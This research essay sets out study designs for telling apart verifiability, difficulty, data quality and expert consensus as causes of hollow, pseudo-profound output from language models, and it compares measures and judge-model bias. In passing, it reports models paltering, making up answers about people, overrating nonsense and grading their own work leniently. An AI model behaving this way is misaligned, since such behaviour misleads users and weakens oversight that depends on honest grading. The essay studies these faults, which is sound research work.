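# Research designs for separating verifiability, difficulty, data quality and consensus as causes of hollow output from language models

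## Hollow output and four explanations for it

Hollow output is text from a language model that seems insightful but makes little or no claim that could be right, wrong or useful. Critics say that models produce more of it in philosophy than in mathematics, and they offer four explanations: nobody can check a philosophical answer during training, philosophical questions are harder, the philosophical text that models learn from is worse, and philosophers do not agree on what a good answer is. Any or all of these could be true, which makes it hard to design a study that tells them apart.

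An example helps. Suppose someone asks a model whether it is wrong to break a promise to a person who has since died. Here is an invented hollow answer:

> A promise to the dead invites us to reconsider what it means to be bound at all. The dead are absent, yet in their absence they are with us more deeply, and it is within this tension that obligation shows its true face. Perhaps the real question is who we become in the keeping.

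And an invented substantive one:

> Breaking a promise to someone who has died can be wrong, even though the dead cannot be disappointed. Most people think we may not freely break a promise to a living person, even one who would never find out. So the duty must rest on something other than disappointment, perhaps on a kind of authority over my conduct that I gave the other person. I am not sure that this authority survives death, since a power of attorney doesn't.

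The hollow answer can't be shown to be mistaken, because it makes no definite claim. It doesn't help a reader decide whether to keep the promise. It would read just as well with "the unborn" or "one's country" in place of "the dead", which suggests that it says nothing specific to the dead. The substantive answer may well be wrong, but a critic who thinks that secret promise-breaking is fine, or that the authority plainly ends at death, would know exactly which sentence to dispute.

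Hollowness is different from error, because a model that gives the wrong date for a treaty has still made a claim. It is also narrower than the subject of *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. That paper covers empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Empty rhetoric is hollow, but paltering isn't, because it involves saying something definite.

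### How developers train a model

Each explanation puts the fault at a particular point in training, so the order of the stages matters.

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and computer code, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts each next word well. This training gives profound and empty passages the same weight, unless developers filter them out. The philosophy in this text includes student essays, forum quarrels and inspirational posts as well as journal articles.

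*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the first phase after text prediction. In this phase, the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. Before it, a model may respond to a question by writing five more, since lists of questions are common on the web, but afterwards it answers the question.

Developers then score the model's own answers. A preference reward is a training score based on which answers human raters liked, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, and developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

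A checkable reward is a training score that comes from an automatic test of the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and describes it as RLHF with a verification function in place of the reward model. In both cases training tries to raise the same kind of quantity:

average score of the model's answers − β × (drift from the starting model)

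The second term limits how far the model moves from its existing behavior, and β sets how heavily that drift counts. Under RLHF, the score is the reward model's estimate of how much people would like the answer. Under RLVR, in the simplest case, it is 1 for an answer that passes the test and 0 for one that fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists such tests: proof checkers and algebra software for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookup for factual questions, and the final result for games. With these tests, there is no flawed reward model for the language model to exploit, though an incorrect answer can still pass a weak test.

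Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a sequence in which a model gets form from examples, then taste from preference tuning, then judgment from checkable reward. Not all pipelines follow this sequence. *Tulu 3* applies checkable reward after preference tuning, but *Olmo 3* (2025), an open release that includes the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), contains one variant that goes straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning.

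An essay about promises to the dead can go through all of these stages except checkable reward, which leaves text, examples and raters' preferences to shape it. Training on raters' preferences has side effects. *Machine Bullshit* reports that, in its tests, RLHF increased every kind of bullshit measured, including empty rhetoric.

### No check during training

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can show an answer to be right or wrong. According to this explanation, training removes fluent non-answers in mathematics because they score zero, but they survive in philosophy because it has no test that would score them that way.

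Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in his essay *Verifiability* that "the new most predictive feature to look at is verifiability" when predicting which tasks AI will master. He reasons that a model can practise verifiable tasks. Practice needs an environment that is resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. On tasks that fail these conditions, models have to improve by imitation or by what he calls "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

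*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some evidence on how far that generalisation goes. It compared models after reinforcement learning on different prompts and rewards. They all improved by similar margins on mathematics and code; on one test of 500 mathematics problems, scores rose from 71.6 to between 77.6 and 81.0. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, models with nearly the same mathematical accuracy scored from 29.9 to 61.2. Improvement on checkable tasks evidently does not determine the quality of open-ended answers. But AlpacaEval scores depend on which answers a judge model (a language model used to grade answers) prefers, and the judge may well prefer hollow ones.

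Wei Dai, a self-taught writer on AI and philosophy, has made this point about philosophy for years. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) calls philosophy "the opposite of math". A proof ends a mathematical debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws. Philosophical arguments and counterarguments may go on forever, and nobody can tell at any given point whether the current answer is final.

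A 2026 post, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, goes further and suggests that checkable reward actively harms philosophy. Such reward may narrow the range of ideas a model produces. It may also train out "I don't know", since declining to answer usually earns the same zero as a wrong answer. The post cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, against 16% for the earlier o1. Finally, checkable reward may make the writing worse, with "sentences that sound right but say little". The post proposes that developers keep a checkpoint from before the heavy checkable reward and try it on philosophy.

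The post acknowledges evidence against its own idea. Researchers have found losses of variety at every stage of training, and had described them in RLHF models by 2022. Part of the loss is only bad answers disappearing, and clever sampling recovers some of the variety. Training on checkable rewards probably also builds abilities that philosophy needs, such as sustaining a long argument and checking its steps. As far as the author knows, nobody has yet built an evaluation that compares checkpoints in this way.

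There are therefore two verifiability explanations, which people tend to confuse. In the neglect version, philosophy output stays hollow because it never receives checkable reward, and adding more checkable reward for mathematics would barely change it. In the damage version, adding that reward would make philosophy output worse.

Both have to explain how people acquire philosophical ability without an answer key. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that unverifiable answers are the main obstacle, but notes that humans made some progress in philosophy even though evolution never rewarded anyone for the right view of time or knowledge. He adds that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write, so philosophers could grade work better than their own. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 study, gives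 some evidence of how well such grading might work. An expert had rated critiques of philosophical and strategic arguments. Of the 58 model-written critiques that the expert thought nearly worthless, an untrained judge model gave 29% a score of 0.9 or more out of 1. For 42 equally bad human-written critiques, the figure was 10%. The model-written critiques had already passed a filter of judge models, so they were somewhat more likely to get a high score from another. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the judge model gave none of them such a score. An untrained judge model would thus have been a very poor reward signal for philosophy, and a modest amount of expert labour made it much better. Verifiability is a matter of degree, and philosophy is at least partly verifiable.

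### Harder questions, worse text, no agreed target

Difficulty is how much skill or time a competent person needs to answer a question well. A model that cannot answer a question still has to write something, and hollow prose can resemble an answer without containing one. If difficulty is the only cause, a model's answers to topology questions that are too hard for it should be as hollow as its answers in philosophy. The strongest evidence for this explanation is philosophy's slow progress. Wei Dai calls philosophy "painfully slow", notes that some of its problems have stayed open for thousands of years, and suggests that it is among the hardest kinds of problem in terms of computational complexity. The explanation also fits Bentham's Bulldog's assessment that models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

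The difficulty explanation fits less well with the fact that the same models make new discoveries on hard problems in mathematics, yet can give a hollow answer to the question about the promise, which a good student could handle in an afternoon. This is only an impression, though, and comparing the difficulty of an ethics question with that of a theorem takes more care.

The data quality explanation places the cause in the first stage of training. Data quality is how much of the training text on a subject is accurate, clear and substantive. If much of the writing labelled philosophy is hollow, a model that predicts it well will produce hollow philosophy too. Wei Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares the problem to the bad hands that image generators used to draw. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, and so is good philosophy. The data contains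 plenty of unhelpful text labelled "philosophy", and philosophy of any kind is a small share of the total. This shortage is harder to fix than the shortage of hand pictures, because developers could take more photographs but nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy.

In his 2019 essay, he divides philosophical work into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and a change in the thinker's own state of mind that alters how he or she does both from then on. Published text contains few examples of good proposals and no direct record of that inner change, so even a model trained on every journal could be learning mostly from finished work. One commenter under the 2024 post wondered whether fine-tuning on the work of a few excellent philosophers, including Derek Parfit and David Lewis, would be enough. That would be the first remedy to try if data quality were the cause.

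Consensus is how far experts agree on the answer to a question, or on what counts as a good answer. In this explanation, hollow output comes from the way answers are scored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters fall into three equal camps with different views on a question. Each rater prefers an answer that takes their own side, then a vague answer, then an answer that takes a rival side. The vague answer will beat any definite answer in two out of three comparisons. Rewarding the model based on these preferences will therefore push it towards vagueness, even though no rater ranks the vague answer first.

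Philosophers do divide somewhat like this. Another commenter under Wei Dai's post on hands imagined a model writing in the style of Jacques Derrida. An analytic philosopher would call the result bad philosophy, while a committed phenomenologist would say the analytic alternative was not philosophy at all. Wei Dai granted the difficulty and replied that if nobody works out in time what philosophers are really doing, developers will presumably filter their data by their own philosophical taste. The lack of consensus would then degrade the model's output through the training text as well as through the raters.

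### Why mathematics against philosophy cannot decide

Wei Dai, the best-known advocate of the worry about philosophy, names all four causes. In his comparison with hands, he says that good philosophical text is scarce and slow to produce, and on checking he writes, "Easy to recognize how well the problem is being solved, no." His earlier essay adds that the problems are extraordinarily hard and the debates endless. He is right to name all four. Philosophy is harder to check than mathematics and arguably harder to do, and it also has less good text for models to learn from and more disagreement among its experts.

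That is what ruins the comparison. A confound is a factor that varies together with the suspected cause and could produce the same result, and here each of the four causes has the other three as confounds. Suppose a team finds that 30% of a model's answers in philosophy are hollow and 10% in mathematics. (These numbers are invented.) If the causes simply add up, then

20 points = share from verifiability + share from difficulty + share from data quality + share from consensus

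The 20-point difference gives one equation with four unknowns. All 20 points could come from verifiability, or each of the four causes could contribute five. Collecting a hundred times as many answers would measure the total very precisely but would not show how much each cause contributes.

Arguing about whether philosophy is a special subject does not help separate the possible causes of hollow output. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science like the others. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, argues that if he is right, an AI that can do the work of the natural and formal sciences should be able to do philosophy too, but it considers Wei Dai's opposite view more likely. A commenter objected that mathematics has set theory and science has at least a rough formal theory of induction, while philosophy has "nothing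 even remotely like them". Even if that is true, a lack of formal methods makes a subject both hard to check and slow to reach consensus, so the objection does not separate those two causes.

The four causes are easier to tell apart on questions where they don't all occur together. Verifiability can vary within a field, since a program can check a proof in modal logic, which is part of philosophy, but only mathematicians can judge whether a new definition in mathematics is fruitful. Verifiability also differs from consensus. Nearly all ethicists agree that slavery is wrong, though no test can prove it, and economists disagree about next year's inflation even though they will have the answer in a year. Designs that can separate the four causes either use questions like these or change one part of training.

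### Where lack of understanding comes in

A general lack of understanding or intention cannot explain why models' output would be more hollow in one field than in another. Many people would nonetheless say that models write hollow text because they understand nothing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a strong claim related to this view. It argues that words have a definite meaning on an occasion only because a speaker intends one, and that models lack the required intentions. Whatever the merits of that argument, it applies equally to a model's correct proof and to the passage about the true face of obligation.

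The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* offers a version that could explain a difference. AI systems perform very well until they fail, often unexpectedly, and they struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. In one experiment, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple mathematical word problems, and several models did dramatically worse. If philosophy repeatedly requires thought far from anything in the training text, a system that only matches patterns would fail there first. But the experiment dates from 2024 and used mathematical problems, so it is weak evidence about current models and no evidence about philosophy in particular. Distance from good training text is also close to what the data-quality explanation describes.

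So lack of understanding can explain only the hollowness that the four causes leave unexplained. If two fields have equally good training data, and their questions are equally checkable, equally hard and equally settled among experts, but a model's output is still hollower in one of them, the four causes do not account for the difference. Lack of understanding then becomes a candidate explanation. It is also a candidate for any hollowness that both fields share.

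### What each explanation predicts

Four designs can improve on the plain comparison. Researchers can match philosophical and mathematical questions for difficulty. They can compare many fields at once by regression, which estimates how hollowness varies with each cause while the others stay fixed. They can follow a field whose answers became checkable at a known time. Or they can train models that differ only in their data or only in their reward. The table treats each explanation as the only cause, and uses the neglect version of the verifiability explanation. If several causes are at work, the results should fall somewhere in between.

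| Explanation | Questions matched for difficulty | Many fields compared by regression | A field that became checkable | Training that changes only the data or only the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check during training | Philosophy stays hollower | Hollowness rises as answers get costlier to check | Hollowness falls once developers train on the new check, and does not fall in similar fields without one | A checkable reward lowers hollowness; better text alone does little |
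| Harder questions | The gap closes | Hollowness rises with the skill or time a question needs | No change, since the questions are as hard as before | Hard questions get hollower answers than easy ones, whatever the data or reward |
| Worse text | Philosophy stays hollower, except on topics with plenty of good text | Hollowness rises as the share of good text falls | No change, unless better text arrives along with the check | Better text lowers hollowness; a new reward alone does little |
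| No agreed target | Philosophy stays hollower on disputed questions only | Hollowness rises with disagreement among experts | No change, unless the check also ends a dispute | Raters who share one standard lower hollowness; raters who disagree do not; better text alone does little |

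## Measuring hollowness the same way in every field

The four explanations predict how hollow a model's answers will be in different fields, so testing them requires a measure that means the same thing in ethics as in number theory. Hollow output gives readers an impression of insight but lacks claims, so a study needs to measure both the readers' impressions and the claims in the text. Measuring only impressions wouldn't distinguish hollow passages from insightful ones, while greetings and apologies would count as hollow if the study measured only the lack of claims.

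### Ratings of profundity

The best-known measure uses readers' ratings of how profound a sentence seems. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, studied why people find depth in meaningless sentences. They took ten sentences from two websites that arrange random buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Participants rated each from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). In the first study, 279 students gave an average rating of 2.6, and over a quarter averaged more than 3, the point labelled "fairly profound".

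The most useful part of the design is that a program picked the words at random, so the researchers knew the sentences were empty without asking anyone's opinion. The ratings are harder to interpret, since a high rating can come from a rater who calls everything profound (response bias) or from one who can't tell empty sentences from meaningful ones (low sensitivity).

To separate sensitivity from response bias, Pennycook and colleagues added motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Sensitivity is the average rating of the quotations minus that of the nonsense. In their last study the quotations averaged 3.13 and the nonsense 2.29, a difference of 0.84. High ratings of the mundane statements indicate response bias. In one study, 22 of 114 participants found these statements unusually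 profound, and they also rated the nonsense higher than the other participants did.

A profundity rating can't measure hollowness in model output, because good philosophy should also get a high rating. The researchers also wanted their nonsense to match their meaningful items more closely. The meaningful quotations use plain words while the nonsense uses buzzwords, so a participant could tell them apart by vocabulary alone. One of the websites that generated the nonsense drew its words from a well-known wellness author, and participants who knew his style may have judged the items by it.

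### Indifference to truth, and empty rhetoric

*Machine Bullshit* proposes a numerical index and a set of labels. The Bullshit Index (BI) measures how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs:

BI = 1 − |r|

r = (mean belief when it claims "true" − mean belief when it claims "false") ÷ (standard deviation of its beliefs) × √(q(1 − q))

A belief here is the probability that the model gives to "yes" when researchers ask it directly whether a statement is true. A claim is what the model tells the user, and q is the share of statements that it claims are true. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, three models hold the same beliefs about four statements.

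| Statement | Belief | Model A claims | Model B claims | Model C claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | true | false | true |
| 2 | 0.8 | true | false | false |
| 3 | 0.2 | false | true | false |
| 4 | 0.1 | false | true | true |
| **BI** | | **0.01** | **0.01** | **1** |

Model A's mean belief is 0.85 for the statements it claims are true and 0.15 for the others. The standard deviation of the beliefs is 0.354 and q is 0.5, so r = 0.7 ÷ 0.354 × 0.5 = 0.99, and the index is 0.01. Model B always claims the opposite of what it believes. Its r is −0.99, but its index is also 0.01 because its claims depend on its beliefs as strongly as Model A's do. Model C's mean belief is 0.5 in both groups, so its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and its index is 1.

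None of the three models is hollow, since each makes four definite claims. A hollow answer has no claims to enter in the claims columns. The passage about how obligation shows its true face doesn't assert or deny that a promise to the dead binds anyone, so the index can't be computed for it. A model could also write hollow prose for most of an answer, make a few sincere claims, and get an index near 0. The paper recommends the index mainly for simple assistant tasks and warns that these probabilities may capture a model's uncertainty poorly.

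The "empty rhetoric" label is much closer to hollowness. It covers fluent, superficially persuasive text that offers "no actionable or factual insight". A judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, assigned the labels that applied to each answer, based on their definitions. Some evidence suggests that the label identifies text without content. In the paper's shopping scenarios, before any RLHF, empty rhetoric had no meaningful effect on how well people chose, whereas paltering and unverified claims made their choices clearly worse.

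People don't agree much about where each label applies, though. The researchers had ten people judge each of 30 scenarios for each label and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The judge model matched the majority verdict on empty rhetoric in 70% of scenarios. It matched in every scenario where at least 80% of the raters agreed, but a comparison between fields will also depend on the harder cases, where raters are more divided.

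In a follow-up, 300 people saw the judge model's verdicts and reasoning before responding, and 96% of their responses on empty rhetoric agreed with the model. The paper acknowledges that seeing the verdict probably influenced them. Raters in a study of hollowness should therefore never see a judge model's verdict before giving their own.

Two of these labels would bias a comparison between fields. "Actionable" suits advice about televisions, but a correct theorem in topology may give readers nothing to act on. The weasel-words label covers qualifiers such as "some" and "might", which honest writers need more often where experts disagree. For example, the substantive answer about promises to the dead contains "perhaps" and "I am not sure". If a study counted hedges as hollowness, that definition alone would make low consensus seem to cause hollowness.

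### Density and dead weight

Raters agree more when asked about one specific fault than when asked for a general verdict. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in areas such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI text, and turned their answers into a list of faults. Three professional copy-editors then looked for these faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries. The editors barely agreed on whether a text was slop overall. Gwet's AC1, an agreement score that copes better than most with very common or very rare labels, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 across the three pairs of editors. It was 0.55 for density, meaning the amount of substantive content relative to length. The editors also agreed more on the overall verdict for news articles alone, so mixing even two kinds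 of everyday text made a common standard harder to apply.

Shaib and colleagues also use automatic measures of density. One is propositional idea density, roughly the share of words that are verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions or conjunctions. It is easy to compute and works the same way in every field. It detects padding but misses hollow prose that is grammatically dense, such as "in their absence they are with us more deeply".

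For philosophy the most developed instrument is a rubric by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They start from the idea that people can judge an argument more reliably than a conclusion. Philosophers don't agree on whether utilitarianism is true. They can still agree that infinite amounts of value cause trouble for it, and that this objection is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite cases. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short position texts, and experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales:

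| Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down the meaning |
| Dead weight | What share of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |

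Critiques also get scores for keeping to a single issue and for overall quality. Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product of strength and centrality.

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of her beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. A better critique is that the second premise contains the "ought", since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. All three gave the bad critique full marks for clarity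 and for having no dead weight, so the rubric distinguishes being wrong from being hollow.

Dead weight is the scale closest to hollowness. The rubric's example is a complaint that a position ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue", without specifying which complexities or why they matter. Bad arguments and mere wordiness don't count as dead weight. The correctness scale would be a poor substitute, because raters are told to give 0.5 to a critique that is too unclear for them to assess any of it, which is more than any of the experts gave the clear mistake about Aunt Dahlia.

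Cooper and colleagues score judge models in two ways. One uses only the overall rating, and in the other dead weight usually counts for 5% of the total. A judge model can therefore score well on this dataset without being able to detect dead weight, so anyone who chooses a judge based on these scores should check its dead-weight ratings separately.

The ratings also take a lot of time. An expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. On a test set of 52 critiques, the raters spent another seven or eight hours discussing their differences. After that, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less, and three remained. Raters with opposite views on a conclusion could still agree on the strength of a critique of it. This agreement is much better than that on empty rhetoric, but the raters were a small group of colleagues, most of whom had worked on the dataset. Strangers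 with the same rubric might agree less.

### The Counterexample Game

Another approach is to test whether extra text adds anything. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models practise a traditional philosophical method. A philosopher wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun". One model looked for a case that the definition gets wrong, such as a stressed professional poker player who hates playing. Another model repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

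Over 50 rounds with models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and conciseness. Accuracy rose modestly for two rounds and then levelled off, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that the same model considered valid fell from 48% to 9%, so later repairs mostly responded to invalid counterexamples.

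Adding 84 words to a definition without improving it is something like hollowness, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to rate style. But the long definitions tended to become lists of special cases, and each item on such a list is a claim that could be wrong, so they are more bloated than hollow. The accuracy rating may also have levelled off because the judge couldn't recognise further improvement. To compare fields, researchers could ask models to revise an answer repeatedly and check whether it becomes more useful for a task, such as sorting new cases or letting a reader complete a proof. The task would have to be about equally hard in each field.

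### Errors of judge models

A study across many fields needs thousands of ratings, and experts can't supply them all. Most researchers will use a judge model for some of the ratings, so its errors can affect the results.

Early evidence suggested that language models were poor judges of hollowness. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models on the sentences from the 2015 experiments. It reported an average profoundness rating of 3.70 for the nonsense, compared with 2.56 from people. GPT-4 overrated the mundane and motivational statements by similar amounts, which looks like response bias, but most of the other models overrated the nonsense in particular. One model, Tk-Instruct, underrated even the motivational quotations, so a low rating for nonsense doesn't by itself show good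 judgment. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't help, but showing it one or a few examples lowered its ratings of nonsense to the human level and left its other ratings unchanged.

BullshitBench tests how models respond to nonsensical prompts. The model-comparison site Arena describes its second version as 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, with three judge models that grade every response and agree roughly 80% of the time. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that on this benchmark, models from every company accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's models began to push back more than 70% of the time. However, a model could reject every false premise and still write hollow answers to sensible questions. The benchmark also includes neither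 philosophy nor pure mathematics.

Judge models can also be too lenient on subtler material. Drucker and Mahowald had five people with philosophical training judge 60 of the counterexamples. They accepted 32% on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. The model's verdict differed from a person's in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those the model accepted what the person had rejected. It therefore overturned roughly 47% of the human rejections but only about 13% of the human acceptances. One counterexample was that children's make-believe is a game without rules. Four of the five people denied that it was a game, but the model accepted the case, appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists. However, the same model had written the counterexamples, so it may have been lenient towards its own work rather than towards philosophy.

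Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the critique that misread Aunt Dahlia's first premise and called it insightful. GPT-5 generally did better on the rubric. On the critiques that everyone had rated, its scores differed from the experts' final average by 0.153, while the experts' first attempts differed by 0.064 to 0.149. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models usually rank above older ones in the dataset, so the best judges today are probably more accurate.

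Judge models may err in a consistent direction. Shaib and colleagues cite evidence that reward models overvalue length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and they found that capable reasoning models couldn't reliably identify slop. Hollow prose has several of these features. Using a panel of judge models won't correct a fault they all share, even if their scores agree closely.

### A procedure for every field

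Raters can measure hollowness by scoring claims and ignoring style. For each sentence, a rater writes down in plain words what it claims, then either what would make the claim wrong or what a reader could do with it. A useful question, distinction or method of proof counts as substance. If the rater can't write anything, the sentence is empty. The hollowness score is the share of words in empty sentences, and raters record separately whether the claims are true. A share is fairer than a count because a long proof may contain fifty claims, while a good answer in ethics contains five. A second group of readers rates the impression of insight from 1 to 5. A text counts as hollow only if both scores pass thresholds the researchers set beforehand.

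Raters can be too charitable. Cooper and colleagues found that raters could easily read an obvious good point into a vague critique, and that models sometimes seemed to make correct points by accident. One safeguard is to have two people independently write down what a sentence claims. If their versions have little in common, the sentence probably didn't make a definite claim. Another is to choose questions that take a lot of explanation to answer well.

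Raters shouldn't know who or what wrote a text. Cooper and colleagues report that raters could often recognise a model's prose even without a label, so an editor can also put all the texts into the same plain format and remove stock phrases while keeping the claims intact. Researchers can't completely hide the field, because a text's subject, such as promises to the dead, can reveal it. But they can mix the fields in random order, keep the hypothesis from the raters, and replace technical terms with letters where the text would still make sense.

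The study also needs planted texts, whose status the researchers know in advance, in every field. Random buzzwords are too easy, so it is better to start with a sound answer and have an expert write a hollow twin with the same length, tone and vocabulary. Suppose the question is why there are infinitely many primes. Here is an invented sound answer:

> Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors are therefore not on the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

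And an invented hollow one:

> The primes go on because arithmetic is never finished with itself. Each new prime is less a number than an opening, a reminder that structure always exceeds the patterns we lay over it.

A third version should be definite and wrong, such as a claim that multiplying the first n primes and adding 1 always gives a new prime. (It doesn't, since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509.) Raters who call this version hollow are confusing hollowness with error. The planted set should also include texts that look empty but are sound, to catch judges that do well on hollow texts by flagging every strange sentence. In *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues collected sentences that resemble nonsense but carry an implied meaning, and found that the models they tested consistently failed to grasp it.

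Only mathematicians can judge some mathematics, and only philosophers can judge some philosophy, so the raters will differ between fields and their standards may differ too. To check, researchers can ask people competent in both fields to rate a sample from each, then compare their ratings with the specialists' ratings. Researchers can also take passages that belong equally to both fields, such as passages on decision theory, and tell half the raters that the passages come from philosophy and the other half that they come from mathematics. If the label changes the scores, the raters aren't applying one standard. The same test works on a judge model and costs little to run.

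Studies should report rater agreement separately for each field, along with the share of texts labelled hollow. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose, with invented numbers, that two raters agree on 88% of texts in both philosophy and mathematics. In philosophy, each rater labels half the texts hollow, so expected chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. In mathematics, each labels a tenth hollow, so expected chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.33. The mathematics ratings look much less reliable because hollow texts are rarer there. Gwet's AC1 reverses the order, giving 0.76 for philosophy and 0.85 for mathematics. Readers need the raw agreement and both statistics to see how the choice of statistic affects the comparison.

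### How an uneven judge distorts the gap

Planted texts show how often a judge catches hollow texts in each field and how often it flags sound ones by mistake. The share that it reports as hollow is then

reported share = (hollow share × catch rate) + (sound share × false-alarm rate)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Field | Truly hollow | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Reported as hollow |
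|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap, judge lenient in philosophy | Mathematics | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| | Philosophy | 30% | 30% | 5% | 12.5% |
| No gap, judge lenient in philosophy | Mathematics | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| | Philosophy | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| No gap, judge harsh in philosophy | Mathematics | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| | Philosophy | 20% | 90% | 25% | 38% |

In the first situation, leniency completely hides a real 20-point gap. In the second, it creates a 12-point gap that makes mathematics look hollower. A judge that is too harsh on philosophy makes philosophy look hollower, which would seem to prove the critics right. A judge that is equally lenient in both fields distorts the gap less. With a catch rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5% in both fields, the real 20-point gap would shrink to 5 points but keep its direction.

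Researchers who know the two rates can undo the distortion:

hollow share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For philosophy in the first situation, this gives (12.5 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5), or 30%, which is correct. The formula works only if the judge is as accurate on the planted texts as on real output, so the hollow twins have to resemble real hollow output.

It also magnifies uncertainty about the catch rate. If the researchers planted 50 hollow texts in philosophy and the judge caught 30% of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%, and the corrected share of hollow philosophy would range from about 20% to about 60%. If the judge caught 90%, the range would be about 27% to 33%. Matching that precision with the lenient judge would take around a thousand planted texts. Improving the judge would probably take less work, since a few hundred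 expert ratings improved the judge so much in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*.

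## Measuring the four causes and deciding which to hold fixed

Researchers can measure the gap in hollowness between philosophy and mathematics if their score means the same thing in every field. To explain the gap, they also need to score each of the four suspected causes. They should score these causes separately for each question, because philosophy includes both whether a formula in modal logic is valid and what the meaning of life is, and a field-wide average would not describe either question accurately.

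Even with perfect measurements of all four causes, researchers trying to isolate one must decide which others to hold fixed, because the causes affect one another. For example, a field where people can check answers also tends to settle its disputes, so holding the level of dispute fixed leaves out part of the effect of verifiability. With the same data, the estimated effect of verifiability can be more than twice as large under one choice as under another.

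### Verifiability

A question may have a checkable answer even though no developer has used the check in training. For instance, a program can test proofs in modal logic, but a developer may have trained only on algebra and code. Whether an answer can be checked and whether developers have used the check in training need separate scores, because the neglect version of the verifiability explanation is about the checks that developers actually used.

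The obvious measure of use in training is the number of training questions of the same kind that came with an automatic test. Anyone can count these in an open release such as Olmo 3, but researchers have to guess for most commercial models. It is also unclear how similar a training question has to be to count. Cooper and colleagues compared several models with and without an extended "thinking" mode, and found that the mode made little difference to how well the models rated philosophical critiques. Their best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over. If so, mathematics questions with automatic tests shouldn't count towards the measure for ethics. The differences were within the margin of error, though, and a model might write better philosophy without getting better at rating it.

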